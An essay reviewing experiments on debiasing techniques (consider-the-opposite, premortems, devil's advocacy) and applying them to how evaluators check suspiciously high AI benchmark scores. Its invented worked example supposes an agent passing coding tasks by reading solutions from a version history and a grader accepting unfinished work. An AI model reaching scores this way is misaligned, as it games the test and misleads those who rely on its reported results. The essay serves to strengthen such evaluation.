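An evaluator asked to list ten ways that a score of 78% could be an artefact might quickly write down leaked answers, a lenient grader and a memorised task, then get stuck and feel reassured that the score is real. A more likely explanation may be that the evaluator has never read the harness code. These experiments measured how probable people thought an outcome was, so they give no direct evidence about any of the three measures, but they are a good reason to keep the list short and to tell reviewers what an empty list means.

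### Attempts to repeat the effect

The most direct challenge to the 1984 result was a 2023 registered report, a type of study in which researchers commit to their methods and a journal reviews the plan before there are results. The researchers compared consider-the-opposite with a lesson about bias and an appeal to social norms. People in the untreated group preferred to read material that agreed with them (selective exposure) and also showed biased assimilation. The appeal to social norms reduced selective exposure, but there was little evidence that the other two techniques did. None of the three significantly reduced biased assimilation, the effect that had disappeared in the 1984 study.

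The later team could have missed a small benefit, but they should have detected an effect that eliminated the bias. Deciding which transcripts to open is also closer to selective exposure than to biased assimilation. If the finding applies to evaluators, knowing that colleagues routinely read the transcripts of successful runs might reduce their bias more than answering a private question on a form.

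Consider-the-opposite did better in a survey experiment on anchoring, the tendency to start an estimate from whatever number is at hand. In *Designing to Debias*, Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues recruited 1,221 managers and employees from the British public sector. Participants set a maximum number of days for answering a citizen's email and rated an employee's performance out of 100. Before each answer, they saw either a low number or a high one. Half also had to give two reasons why that number was inappropriate.

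| Average answer | Low number | Low number, with prompt | High number | High number, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days to answer an email | 3.7 | 5.2 | 23.7 | 19.0 |
| Performance rating | 69.7 | 71.7 | 88.2 | 81.6 |

All four shifts were statistically significant. The prompt reduced the effect of the choice of number from 20 days to about 14 for the average deadline, and from nearly 19 points to 10 for the performance ratings. It therefore removed roughly a third of the anchoring effect in the first task and half in the second, with almost no extra effort.

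However, the prompt told participants that the number was wrong and in which direction. People who saw a high number had to explain why it was too high, and people who saw a low number had to explain why it was too low. Nagtegaal and colleagues chose this wording because earlier research had found it more effective than asking for reasons in general. But a reviewer who has to explain why a benchmark score is too high will probably come to believe that it is, whether or not anything went wrong in the test. Neither task had a correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the prompt made anyone more accurate, helped them catch errors or led them to reject sound results.

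Nagtegaal and colleagues chose two reasons partly because the people they consulted beforehand found it harder to come up with a third. They also cite Sanna's experiments as proof that two reasons reduce hindsight bias, but those experiments did not establish this.

*The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* reports a less consistent benefit in a related experiment, in which people rated a supplier after seeing a high anchor. Those who considered the opposite rated the supplier 5.75 for cost, compared with 6.21 among those who didn't, and put the chance of using it again at 68% rather than 74%. Both differences are significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the prompt can't raise the ratings. The difference in service ratings was smaller and could easily be due to chance.

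### Asking what is missing

Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that people are overconfident partly because they overlook the evidence they don't have. An evaluator may have good reasons to believe a score and never notice that nobody has checked whether the test environment had internet access. Noticing this gap adds no evidence against the score, but it should make the evaluator less confident.

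In one experiment, 254 people answered eight general-knowledge questions, each with four options, and said how confident they were. One group did only this. A second group also had to write two reasons supporting an option they had rejected, a version of consider-the-opposite that psychologists call consider-the-alternative. A third had to name two pieces of missing information that would help them decide. When asked which of four cars had the biggest engine, for example, they might write that they didn't know whether one was a saloon or an SUV. Overconfidence here means average confidence minus the share of correct answers.

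| | Confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| Reasons for a rejected option | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |
| Missing information | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |

The two prompts seem to have worked in different ways. Naming missing information lowered people's confidence. Arguing for a rejected option didn't change their confidence but led to more correct answers, presumably because some people talked themselves out of a mistake. The share of wrong answers fell from 62.4% to 55.8%, a drop of about a tenth, which is the closest these experiments come to a detection rate. An earlier experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, with only two options per question, had found a similar gain, from 62.9% correct to 69.7%.

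But the next experiment did not reproduce the gain in accuracy. Walters and colleagues gave 250 people two-option questions drawn at random from a much larger pool. Participants answered ten questions without a prompt and then ten with one. Those prompted to argue for the option they had rejected got 62.6% right, against 63.5% without the prompt, and their overconfidence hardly changed. Prompting people to name missing information reduced overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8, but it didn't affect accuracy either.

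The questions covered nine topics, so the researchers could also check whether the prompt reduced justified confidence. In the four topics where people were usually overconfident, naming missing information cut overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8. It had no significant effect in the other five, where confidence was about right or too low. A prompt that had the same effect on reviewers of AI results would lower confidence mainly in doubtful scores and cause few false rejections. However, the evidence is only suggestive, because the difference between the two groups of topics just missed statistical significance (p = 0.063). The prompted questions also always came second, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

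One of the researchers later wrote in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Managers Can Curb Overconfidence* that considering the alternative is an imprecise method that makes some people lose confidence unnecessarily. This claim goes further than the paper does. In the third experiment, the prompt had no significant effect on overconfidence in either group of subjects, so there is little sign of harm or benefit.

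Walters and colleagues point out that any prompt of this kind can only help people name gaps they know enough to recognise. A reviewer who doesn't know that a codebase's version history can contain the solution to a coding task will not list it as something to check. A prompt may remind experts of something they forgot, but novices need to be taught it first.

Exercises that make people consider other possibilities may not make them more doubtful. Some researchers had recommended asking forecasters for a belief distribution, in which they assign a probability to every range of possible outcomes. Hu and Simmons, in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the apparent drop in overconfidence came from the response form. Someone who sees eight boxes may put a few percentage points into each out of politeness, which makes the forecast look more cautious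 than the forecaster is.

Hu and Simmons ran ten preregistered experiments in which people predicted the results of American football games or the preferences of other participants. Some people filled in a belief distribution first, and then everyone answered the same questions about how confident they were in their best guess. Hu and Simmons expected the exercise to reduce confidence. It sometimes had no effect but usually raised confidence, apparently because distributing the probabilities reinforced what people already believed. The researchers also tried several ways of making people less confident, which either did nothing or backfired.

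This suggests a risk in having evaluation teams use forms to prompt doubt. A reviewer who assigns a small probability to each of eight kinds of artefact may trust the score more afterwards without having seriously questioned it.

### People who check for a living

Experiments on financial auditors should be especially relevant because auditors review accounts that a company's managers would like to be true. Auditing specialists distinguish neutral auditors, who assume neither honesty nor dishonesty, from auditors with presumptive doubt, who assume some dishonesty until the evidence indicates otherwise.

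In 2014, Luc Quadackers, Tom Groot and Arnold Wright compared these attitudes in 96 auditors from a large firm in the Netherlands. They measured how trusting each auditor was and then presented a case for review. Low trust predicted sceptical judgements better than a questionnaire on neutral scepticism did, particularly when the client looked risky. The study measured temperament and did not randomly assign some auditors to be told to presume doubt, so the finding may not carry over to such an instruction. Sceptical judgements are also not necessarily correct, since an auditor who distrusts everybody will be sceptical of honest accounts too.

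*What happened and what proves you wrong?*, an experiment on criminal investigation, comes closer to testing an instruction. Participants read a case whose details pointed towards one suspect and then proposed steps for the investigation. The researchers had told some of them to focus on the evidence and others to focus on what would prove a theory false. The outcome is useful because it concerns what people would do next, not how sure they feel. The researchers doubt that participants were just repeating their instructions, since people in each group often proposed steps of the kind that the other group had heard about. They concede, though, that the case may not have produced a strong bias towards the suspect, which would have left the instructions little to correct.

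### Whether training removes the need for a prompt

A prompt works only when somebody remembers to use it. If training could make people doubt welcome results by habit, teams wouldn't need a script.

The broadest evidence comes from students. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. They could pool results on how often people committed biases from 41 of the studies, and found an average benefit of 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student would do better than about 60% of untrained students, compared with 50% if training had no effect.

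Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. Swaryandini and colleagues rated every trial as having an unclear or high risk of bias, and they saw some risk that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. They also question how well the lessons transfer outside the classroom. The average covers trials on many biases, so it doesn't estimate the effect of training on asymmetric scrutiny alone.

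Some individual trials have been more encouraging. Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported in 2015 that a single session, in which people played a computer game or watched a video about bias, reduced several biases on written tests, and that the benefit lasted at least two months. This is a better result than a prompt could produce, because nobody reminded the participants to doubt anything during the later test, although they did know they were being tested.

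In 2019, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge dealt with this problem by testing graduate students for bias without telling them. The test was a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and the students took similar training either before or after working on it. Those trained beforehand were less likely to choose the solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis. Course timetables determined who trained first, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and the students had no stake in the fictional decision. Even so, this is the best evidence that training can affect how people handle a problem when nobody has mentioned bias.

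Evidence from working professionals is weaker than it may look. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested people who help a European government estimate the risk of disasters such as floods, pandemics and terrorism. The researchers compared the 56 analysts who completed the study, more than half of all such analysts in the country, with 116 master's students in related subjects.

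Everyone took a test, heard a 15-minute scripted lecture on bias, worked through a business case, and took a second test. The case, Carter Racing, is another adaptation of the Challenger decision. One type of test question came from the card puzzle that Dawson and her colleagues used, and another concerned how people identify the cause of an outcome. Each person's score was the share of questions they answered in a biased way.

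Analysts gave fewer biased answers than students, even on questions that had nothing to do with national risk. Both groups improved by about the same amount after the training. But even at their best, analysts still gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions, and students to more than 45%.

The title attributes the improvement to the training, but no group took both tests without the training. People may have done better the second time because they had just practised on similar questions. They may also have worked out from the lecture what the researchers wanted. Heerma van Voss and colleagues gave half the participants the two sets of questions in the opposite order, so an easier second test can't explain the change. They also report that the people with the most biased scores at first improved the most. Some of that improvement would happen without training, because an unusually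 bad score is partly bad luck and the next one tends to be closer to the average.

The second test came straight after the training, so the study doesn't show whether the improvement lasted even a day. Both analysts and students also rated themselves as less biased than average, and these ratings were unrelated to how biased their answers were. If evaluators are similar, a rule that reviewers should use a doubt prompt when they feel they might be biased will miss many of the people who need it.

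### What a direct test would require

Lord's experiment measured a gap in ratings, and the multiple-choice experiments measured something like how often people catch their own mistakes. None of these studies planted errors in both welcome and unwelcome results, randomly assigned some reviewers a prompt, and counted the errors that reviewers caught. The studies also didn't include sound but surprising results to see how many the prompted reviewers would reject.

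Such an experiment is feasible if the gap is large. Suppose a prompt moved reviewers from the 40% and 80% catch rates of the earlier worked example to 70% and 90%, which would halve the gap to 20 points. To detect that change, researchers would need four groups of reviewers, with each group seeing one kind of error, with or without the prompt. The usual formula for the size of each group is:

n = 7.84 × [0.4 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1] / 0.20² ≈ 137

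The factor 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. The bracket adds up the random variation in the four catch rates, and 0.20 is the change in the gap. The formula gives about 550 reviewers if each checks one result, or fewer if each checks several. Adding a group of sound results to count false rejections would raise the number somewhat.

If the gap is as small as the 1.4 points in Ferman and Finamor's data, the same experiment is impractical because it would need around 50,000 people to show that a prompt had closed the gap. Researchers would do better to test whether the prompt raises the detection rate.

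### A prompt for an AI result

The prompt below adapts the wording of Lord, Lepper and Preston to a benchmark score, and nobody has tested it. Like theirs, it keeps the method fixed and reverses the result. It asks for checks rather than a confidence level, because a reviewer can become less confident without finding anything. It stops at two checks because of the backfire in Sanna's experiments. It also asks about missing information, because that question lowered misplaced confidence in both experiments where Walters and colleagues tested it. The example assumes that the team forecast 50% and the model scored 78%, so the imagined score is 22%, the same distance below the forecast.

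> 1. Suppose the same tasks, tools and grader had produced a score of 22%. What would you have checked before believing it? Choose up to two checks you have not yet made on the real result, and make them now.
>
> 2. Name one thing you do not know about this run that could change your view of the score. Where could you find it out?
>
> 3. If you cannot think of a check, ask someone who knows the test environment better than you. Running out of ideas is not evidence that the score is right.
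>
> 4. Write down what you found. If you found a fault, estimate how much it changed the score. If you found none, do not mark the result down just because it surprised you.

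## Experiments on premortems

In a premortem, people are told that something has gone wrong and asked to explain it, whereas consider-the-opposite leaves open whether anything has. The psychologist Gary Klein made premortems popular with managers. When Dickinson (2018) reviewed the subject in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, a Google search returned 278,000 results, but there were only a handful of experiments. Nearly all of them concerned plans not yet carried out.

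### Klein's procedure

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes a meeting at the start of a project:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone silently writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including reasons they would normally be too polite to mention.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one new reason at a time until the list is complete.
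5. The project manager later uses the list to strengthen the plan.

In a premortem, participants assume that a failure has already happened and explain what caused it, instead of considering what might go wrong, as in an ordinary review. Everyone takes part in explaining the failure, whereas in devil's advocacy one person is usually assigned to argue against the group.

One of Klein's examples is a project to put planning software for air campaigns on military laptops. A team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the premortem that the software would take hours to run on some of the laptops. The developers already had a faster method but had been reluctant to mention it. At another company, a premortem revealed that the team would not have time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned the deadline in the 90-minute kickoff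 meeting.

In both stories, somebody already knew about the problem, and the exercise got them to say so. McDermott (2023) describes how easily people stay quiet. At a class on premortems, Klein asked the audience for comments on the agenda and got none, although McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events. An engineer who knows that a grader is lenient might also stay quiet while colleagues celebrate a high score. A premortem could help that team a good deal, but it would help less if nobody knew about the fault.

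### Where the 30% figure comes from

Klein credits the idea to a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington on prospective hindsight, which means imagining that a future event has already happened. According to Klein, they found that this "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

Collins points out in *The premortem* that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened, but that Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess how good the reasons were. The experiments therefore don't support the word "correctly." *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a later paper on helping clinic patients stop smoking, makes a stronger claim. It cites the same experiments for a 30% gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes, which a count of reasons can't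 support.

Thirty per cent more reasons might mean thirteen instead of ten. If the extra three are variations on the first ten, a team will find no additional errors by checking them.

Mitchell and her colleagues varied whether an event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain, and found that certainty mattered more. When people took an event as certain, they gave longer explanations and drew more on specific episodes. Imagining oneself in the future may therefore add little to a premortem, and most of the benefit may come from treating the failure as a fact. This is mildly encouraging for evaluators, because a finished score is already in the past.

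### Confidence in a plan

In 2010, Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins compared the premortem with other ways of reviewing a plan. They had 178 university students assess a plan for responding to an H1N1 flu outbreak. Some did a premortem, others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, or wrote a critique, and a control group did none of these. Collins reports that the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or cons alone.

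Dickinson describes this as a reduction in overconfidence, but nobody carried out the plan, so nobody knows how much confidence it deserved. If the plan was good, the premortem may have made the students' judgement worse.

The students then wrote down solutions to the problems they had listed, and confidence rose most in the premortem group, although no one had tried any of the solutions. An evaluation team could likewise feel reassured by a list of checks it has not yet run.

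In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students. The plan was to give everyone at a university five days to change their email password after a possible security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than students who imagined that it had succeeded or who did an unrelated task (p = 0.024). A second experiment, with 43 students, showed no significant difference between doing the premortem alone and doing it in a group, but an experiment that small could easily miss a modest difference.

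Related exercises have done less well when researchers compared people's confidence with what happened. *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) asked lawyers to set a goal for a case and estimate their chances of achieving it. The lawyers were overconfident, and the estimates of those who first listed reasons they might fall short were no more accurate than the others'. Lawrence Sanna and Norbert Schwarz had reported in 2004 that students could overcome overconfidence about an exam by listing reasons they might do badly, but Munnich, Ortega and colleagues could not replicate this result in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (2018). These exercises asked about a failure that might happen, so a true premortem might do better, but the confidence experiments with students don't show that premortems make people more accurate.

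Tests on AI forecasters did have correct answers to score against. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models from 2024 100 yes-or-no questions about events after their training data ended. They tried 38 prompts, including a premortem, and measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

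The models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227. The premortem improved the score by 0.008, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.77 after correcting for the number of prompts). In a second study, a prompt that combined the premortem with another exercise in imagining scenarios made forecasts slightly worse, but again not significantly. Unlike the students, the models did not become more hesitant. Their forecasts averaged 15.4 percentage points away from 50% with the premortem, compared with 13.4 points with the plain prompt, although most of the other prompts had the same effect. The models were forecasting rather than reviewing, so these results provide little evidence about whether a premortem helps anyone find a fault.

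### Whether the reasons are better

The best evidence that premortems produce better reasons comes from an experiment by Don Gallop, Charles Willy and John Bischoff, published in 2016. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Some teams ran premortems (51 people) and the others brainstormed (50 people). Each team had 45 minutes to identify risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact, and to recommend changes.

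Senior academics then scored the teams' work without knowing which method each team had used. A risk counted as high quality if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. Because the scenario came from a real project, the panel could also check whether teams had named the "black swans", improbable but potentially catastrophic risks that the original planners had missed.

The premortem teams identified more high-quality risks, recommended better changes and were more likely to name the black swans. In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, the thesis based on this work, Gallop reports that the premortem beat brainstorming in three of the hypothesis tests.

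The count of black swans comes closer to a detection rate than anything else in these trials, because the risks were real and the panel knew what they were. But with four to six people per team, there were only 17 to 25 teams, or roughly ten for each method. Suppose 20% of brainstorming teams would name a particular black swan, compared with 70% of premortem teams. The sample-size formula used earlier for doubt prompts gives:

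n = 7.84 × [0.2 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3] / 0.50² ≈ 12 teams per method

The experiment therefore had slightly too few teams for an 80% chance of detecting even a difference that large. Significant results from small trials also tend to overstate the size of the difference.

Brainstorming may also be a weak baseline. Keysor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that people brainstorming in groups come up with fewer unique ideas than people working alone. Klein's procedure starts with people writing alone, so if Gallop's teams followed it, some of their advantage may have come from that step rather than from imagining failure. A fairer comparison would give both groups time to write alone and tell only one of them that the project had failed.

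Later experiments at Michigan Technological University compared the premortem with imagining the worst case. Among 72 people reviewing their group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons for failure and solutions, though of different kinds. Among 82 people reviewing a complex, unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. Whether the premortem produces more reasons may therefore depend on the task and the method it is compared with.

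Another experiment from the same university followed people as they carried out their plans. *Premortem light* (2016) reports on 48 students in the ROTC, a US programme that trains military officers, who tackled six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. Each team used a shortened premortem for half the challenges and its usual plan review for the other half. With the premortem, teams made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often and made fewer errors, and the course took no longer overall. A fuller account, which gives the number of cadets as 52, also reports fewer fouls and no change in planning and execution time.

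This result is more useful than a drop in confidence because the cadets performed better afterwards. But they avoided mistakes in work they had yet to do, which is a different task from finding an error in somebody's finished work. For an evaluation team, the closest equivalent is a premortem held before the run, when there is still time to fix the grader or remove leaked answers.

### Blaming the benchmark

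People doing a premortem can list many reasons for failure and attribute none of them to themselves. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer report three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. In the studies, 937 people made predictions about basketball playoffs, 708 made predictions in fantasy football, and 615 set themselves a health goal. In the pilot, 85 people set a goal for solving anagrams.

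After making a prediction or setting a goal, some participants did a premortem, in which they imagined a bad outcome and listed at least two reasons for it. Depending on the study, others imagined a good outcome, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or skipped the exercise. Premortems lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. They also led people to give more reasons outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and fewer about their own skill or effort, a pattern psychologists call self-serving attribution.

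People who predict basketball results may be right to blame luck when they do badly, because they have no control over the players. The evidence of bias is that people who imagined doing well at the same task gave fewer outside reasons than people who imagined doing badly.

For an AI evaluator, outside causes might include ambiguous benchmark tasks or an unannounced change by the model's developer. Inside causes would include a bug in the evaluator's scoring code or a decision to publish before reading the transcripts. If evaluators behave like Gandhi's participants, they could spend a premortem discussing the benchmark and never check their own code. Nobody has tested this on evaluators, but a team can guard against it by requiring at least one cause that involves its own work.

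Gandhi and her colleagues also gave participants a chance to act, for example by doing more research or changing their prediction. The premortem did not change how often they did so. This is a bigger problem for evaluators than misplaced blame, because evaluators who doubt a result still have to check it to find any errors.

However, Dickinson describes a study by Margaret Luth and colleagues of 187 undergraduates in six classes, in which teams that held a premortem took steps to improve their results. Those teams had a semester of work ahead of them, and Klein's exercise ends with somebody revising the plan. People may be more likely to act when the procedure assigns someone to do so.

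### From a plan to a finished score

No study seems to have tested a premortem in which a team that has finished an evaluation imagines having had to retract the score. The closest study is a 2009 experiment by Ken Trotman, Roger Simnett and Amna Khalifa with 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Dickinson reports that a premortem helped the auditors come up with more and better fraud risks than brainstorming did, though this doesn't show that they would detect more fraud.

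Unlike a team reviewing a plan, a team reviewing a finished score can test its imagined reasons for a fault immediately. Any fault has already happened and may have left traces in the transcripts, the code or the graded answers.

It may help to read a few transcripts before the exercise. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict which factual questions their forecasts of basketball games would disagree about. They grouped similar questions and counted how many groups contained both a predicted question and a real disagreement. Only 13% did, compared with 39% when the labels were shuffled. Questions taken from a single finished forecast came much closer to the shuffled figure, at 19% compared with 25%. People may be better than these models at anticipating what matters, but reading a few transcripts first is a quick precaution.

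Assuming failure is riskier when a team reviews a score than when it reviews a plan. Preparing for failures that never happen may still improve a good plan, but marking down a sound score for imagined faults does not make it more accurate. None of the premortem trials counted false rejections, but the fall in confidence among Veinott's students is a reason to expect some.

Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn that participants in government premortems may water down a plan or drag out the process "in a futile effort to minimize all risk". They also worry about leaks, so they have held premortems in a trusted group without a written record. Evaluators would do better to keep a record, because readers of a published score need to know what the team checked.

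None of the trials measured the scrutiny gap either, because none compared how well people found errors in welcome and unwelcome results. Such a trial would need a matching exercise for disappointing scores, in which the team assumes it later had to correct the score upwards.

### A premortem on a score that doubled overnight

This example uses invented numbers. An agent passed 68 of 200 coding tasks on Monday, or 34%. On Tuesday it scored 68%. Overnight, the team had given the agent a new planning tool, and an engineer had rebuilt the harness.

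In the premortem, the leader gives both scores and lists everything that changed between the runs, and everyone reads two transcripts of tasks that the agent failed on Monday and passed on Tuesday. The leader then declares the failure: "It is three months from now, and we have retracted the 68%. The agent was no better on Tuesday than on Monday. What happened?" Everyone writes in silence for five minutes, listing up to three specific reasons, at least one of which must be a mistake that the team itself could have made. Each person then reads out one reason at a time, and the team attaches a check to each and names someone to run it. After running the checks, the team drops the assumption that the score was wrong and corrects the score only for faults it has found.

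The team's list might look like this:

| Imagined cause | Source | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The new harness dropped 100 tasks that timed out, so 68 passes became 68% | Team | Count the tasks graded each day |
| The new grader accepts unfinished work | Team | Run the new grader on Monday's saved answers |
| The new test environment includes a version history with the solutions | Team | Search Tuesday's transcripts for commands that read it |
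| Somebody posted the solutions online | Outside | Rerun the newly passed tasks without internet access |

Suppose the count shows that the harness graded all 200 tasks on both days, so Tuesday's score means 136 passes. In the second check, the team finds that the new grader accepts some of Monday's unfinished answers. The team fixes the grader and runs it on both sets of answers. Monday's score stays at 34%, but 16 of Tuesday's passes become failures, leaving 120 passes, or 60%. The other two checks reveal no faults. The team publishes 60% with a list of the checks, and does not lower the score further for faults it imagined but did not find.

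## Experiments on assigned dissent

Assigned dissent gives one person or a few the job of looking for faults, whereas a premortem gives it to everyone. The best-known form is devil's advocacy, named after an office of the Catholic Church that the psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). From 1587, the Church had somebody argue against each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. Most of the people deciding, including the Pope, tended to favour the candidate. The Church abolished the traditional position in 1983.

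The original devil's advocate argued only against a conclusion that people wanted to reach. Experimenters have studied whether groups make better decisions when someone is required to dissent, and whether the critic has to believe the objections.

### Two ways to organise an argument

A devil's advocate attacks the group's conclusion but doesn't have to offer another one. In dialectical inquiry, the critics also build a full rival case, starting from assumptions opposite to the group's. In management experiments, a group typically splits in half and works like this:

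| Step | Devil's advocacy | Dialectical inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One half writes a recommendation, with the facts and assumptions behind it | The same |
| 2 | The other half gives every reason it can find for rejecting the recommendation | The other half writes down opposite assumptions and builds a rival recommendation on them |
| 3 | The first half revises its work until both halves can accept it | The two halves debate and agree which assumptions survive |
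| 4 | The group writes down the final version | The group writes a recommendation based on the surviving assumptions |

In 1981, the management researcher Cosier called the rival case a fundamental difference between the methods and suggested that groups might not need it to get the benefits of arguing.

If a model scores 78% on a benchmark, a devil's advocate might object that nobody has shown that the grader rejects unfinished work. A critic using dialectical inquiry would instead assume that the model had found the answers somewhere, and work out what else would then be true. For example, the model should have passed mostly tasks with published solutions, and in unusually few steps. This alternative explanation takes longer to prepare than an objection, but it gives the team specific things to look for in the transcripts.

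### Arguing compared with agreeing

In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with consensus, in which people talk until everyone can accept a decision. Their groups worked on a complex business strategy problem. Both methods led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But people in the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were more eager to work together again.

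*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared what groups produced with what their members could do alone. Groups that used either kind of argument did significantly better than their average member, but consensus groups did not. If the same is true of evaluators, four reviewers who talk until they agree on a score may not judge the result much better than one of them would have alone.

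It is less clear which kind of argument works better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Devil's advocacy produced better assumptions, the opposite of the 1986 result, but those groups took longer. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies from the previous fifty years. Devil's advocacy did better in experiments, while case studies inside organisations supported dialectical inquiry. Fjermestad notes that managers led the process in the organisations but not in the experiments.

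Charles Schwenk pooled the laboratory results in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart's (2003) summary, individuals who heard from a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who did not. Much of this research used a different kind of task from the 1986 study. Schwenk's earlier experiments with Cosier, for instance, measured how accurately people made predictions, and usually compared devil's advocacy with expert advice that nobody had criticised. Because a prediction can be right or wrong, these tasks are more informative about accuracy than a rating of a business plan. But reading a critique of somebody else's advice is easier than hearing a colleague criticise your own result.

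A later review, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, drew a random sample from more than 2,000 studies and judged the evidence for devil's advocacy to be moderate to strong. The cause of the benefit is still in some doubt. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, point out that these techniques also impose a structure on the discussion. A group that must write down its assumptions and review them in stages might do better even if nobody criticised anything.

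### The same words from a sincere critic

Nemeth and colleagues published two experiments in 2001 that compared a devil's advocate with a sincere critic, or authentic dissenter. In the first, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case by choosing one of eight bands, the lowest being "$1 to $75,000" and the highest "over $525,000". The researchers had chosen a case in which they expected everyone to favor a low amount at first, and every participant did start below $150,000.

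All the messages participants saw from the others were scripted. Two of the others always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too, argued sincerely for high compensation, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere critic and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted the thoughts, separated original ones from paraphrases of what others had said, and noted which side each supported. People who had faced the sincere critic generally had the most original thoughts and considered both sides about equally. Those who had faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their own position than the sincere critic's group did. Nemeth concludes that they "seem to be convincing themselves that they were right all along".

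The comparison behind this conclusion doesn't fully support it. People might think more one-sidedly after hearing an advocate than after hearing a sincere critic, but still less one-sidedly than if nobody had disagreed. Showing that an advocate does harm requires comparing people who faced one with people who faced no critic, and Nemeth's magazine account does not report that comparison for the direction of their thoughts. It is also unclear whether balanced thoughts were more accurate, because the case had no correct figure.

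The second experiment tested whether a devil's advocate works better if people know that the advocate is sincere. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, with an accomplice of the experimenters typing the same prepared objections each time. In three versions, the accomplice played a devil's advocate, and the group either didn't know the advocate's own opinion, knew the advocate disagreed with the objections, or knew the advocate believed them. In a fourth version, the critic believed the objections and nobody had asked for a devil's advocate.

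Participants then suggested as many solutions to the problem as they could. Only those who had faced the unassigned, sincere critic came up with more solutions, and their solutions were also more creative. The three devil's advocates did not differ significantly on any measure. Being asked to play the role seems to have removed the benefit, even when the group knew that the advocate believed the arguments.

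Schulz-Hardt and colleagues doubt that results like these carry over to ordinary meetings, because reading a dissenting view on a screen may differ from discussing it. An advocate who can answer questions and follow up a weak reply might do better than one who can only recite a script.

### What groups look for and what they find

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied groups whose members talk to each other. They put 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately preferred the same option, while in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy. The researchers looked at whether groups searched mainly for information that supported the option they already favoured.

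Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did, apparently in part by making groups less confident. Measuring this bias is closer to an evaluator's job than counting thoughts or solutions, since a team that likes a score must also decide whether to look for evidence against it. But the experiment had only 67 groups, made up of 201 people. If about half used devil's advocacy, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of roughly 0.7 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001), reviewing their research on groups of two to seven people, report that devil's advocacy does reduce the bias, though less than real disagreement does.

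Searching more evenly is useful only if it helps groups find the right answer. Psychologists test this with hidden profiles, problems in which each group member knows something the others don't and nobody can identify the best choice from their own information. In an AI evaluation, one person might know that an engineer had changed the grader, another that the agent's answers had become shorter, and a third that the score had doubled. Together these facts would suggest that the new grader was accepting unfinished work.

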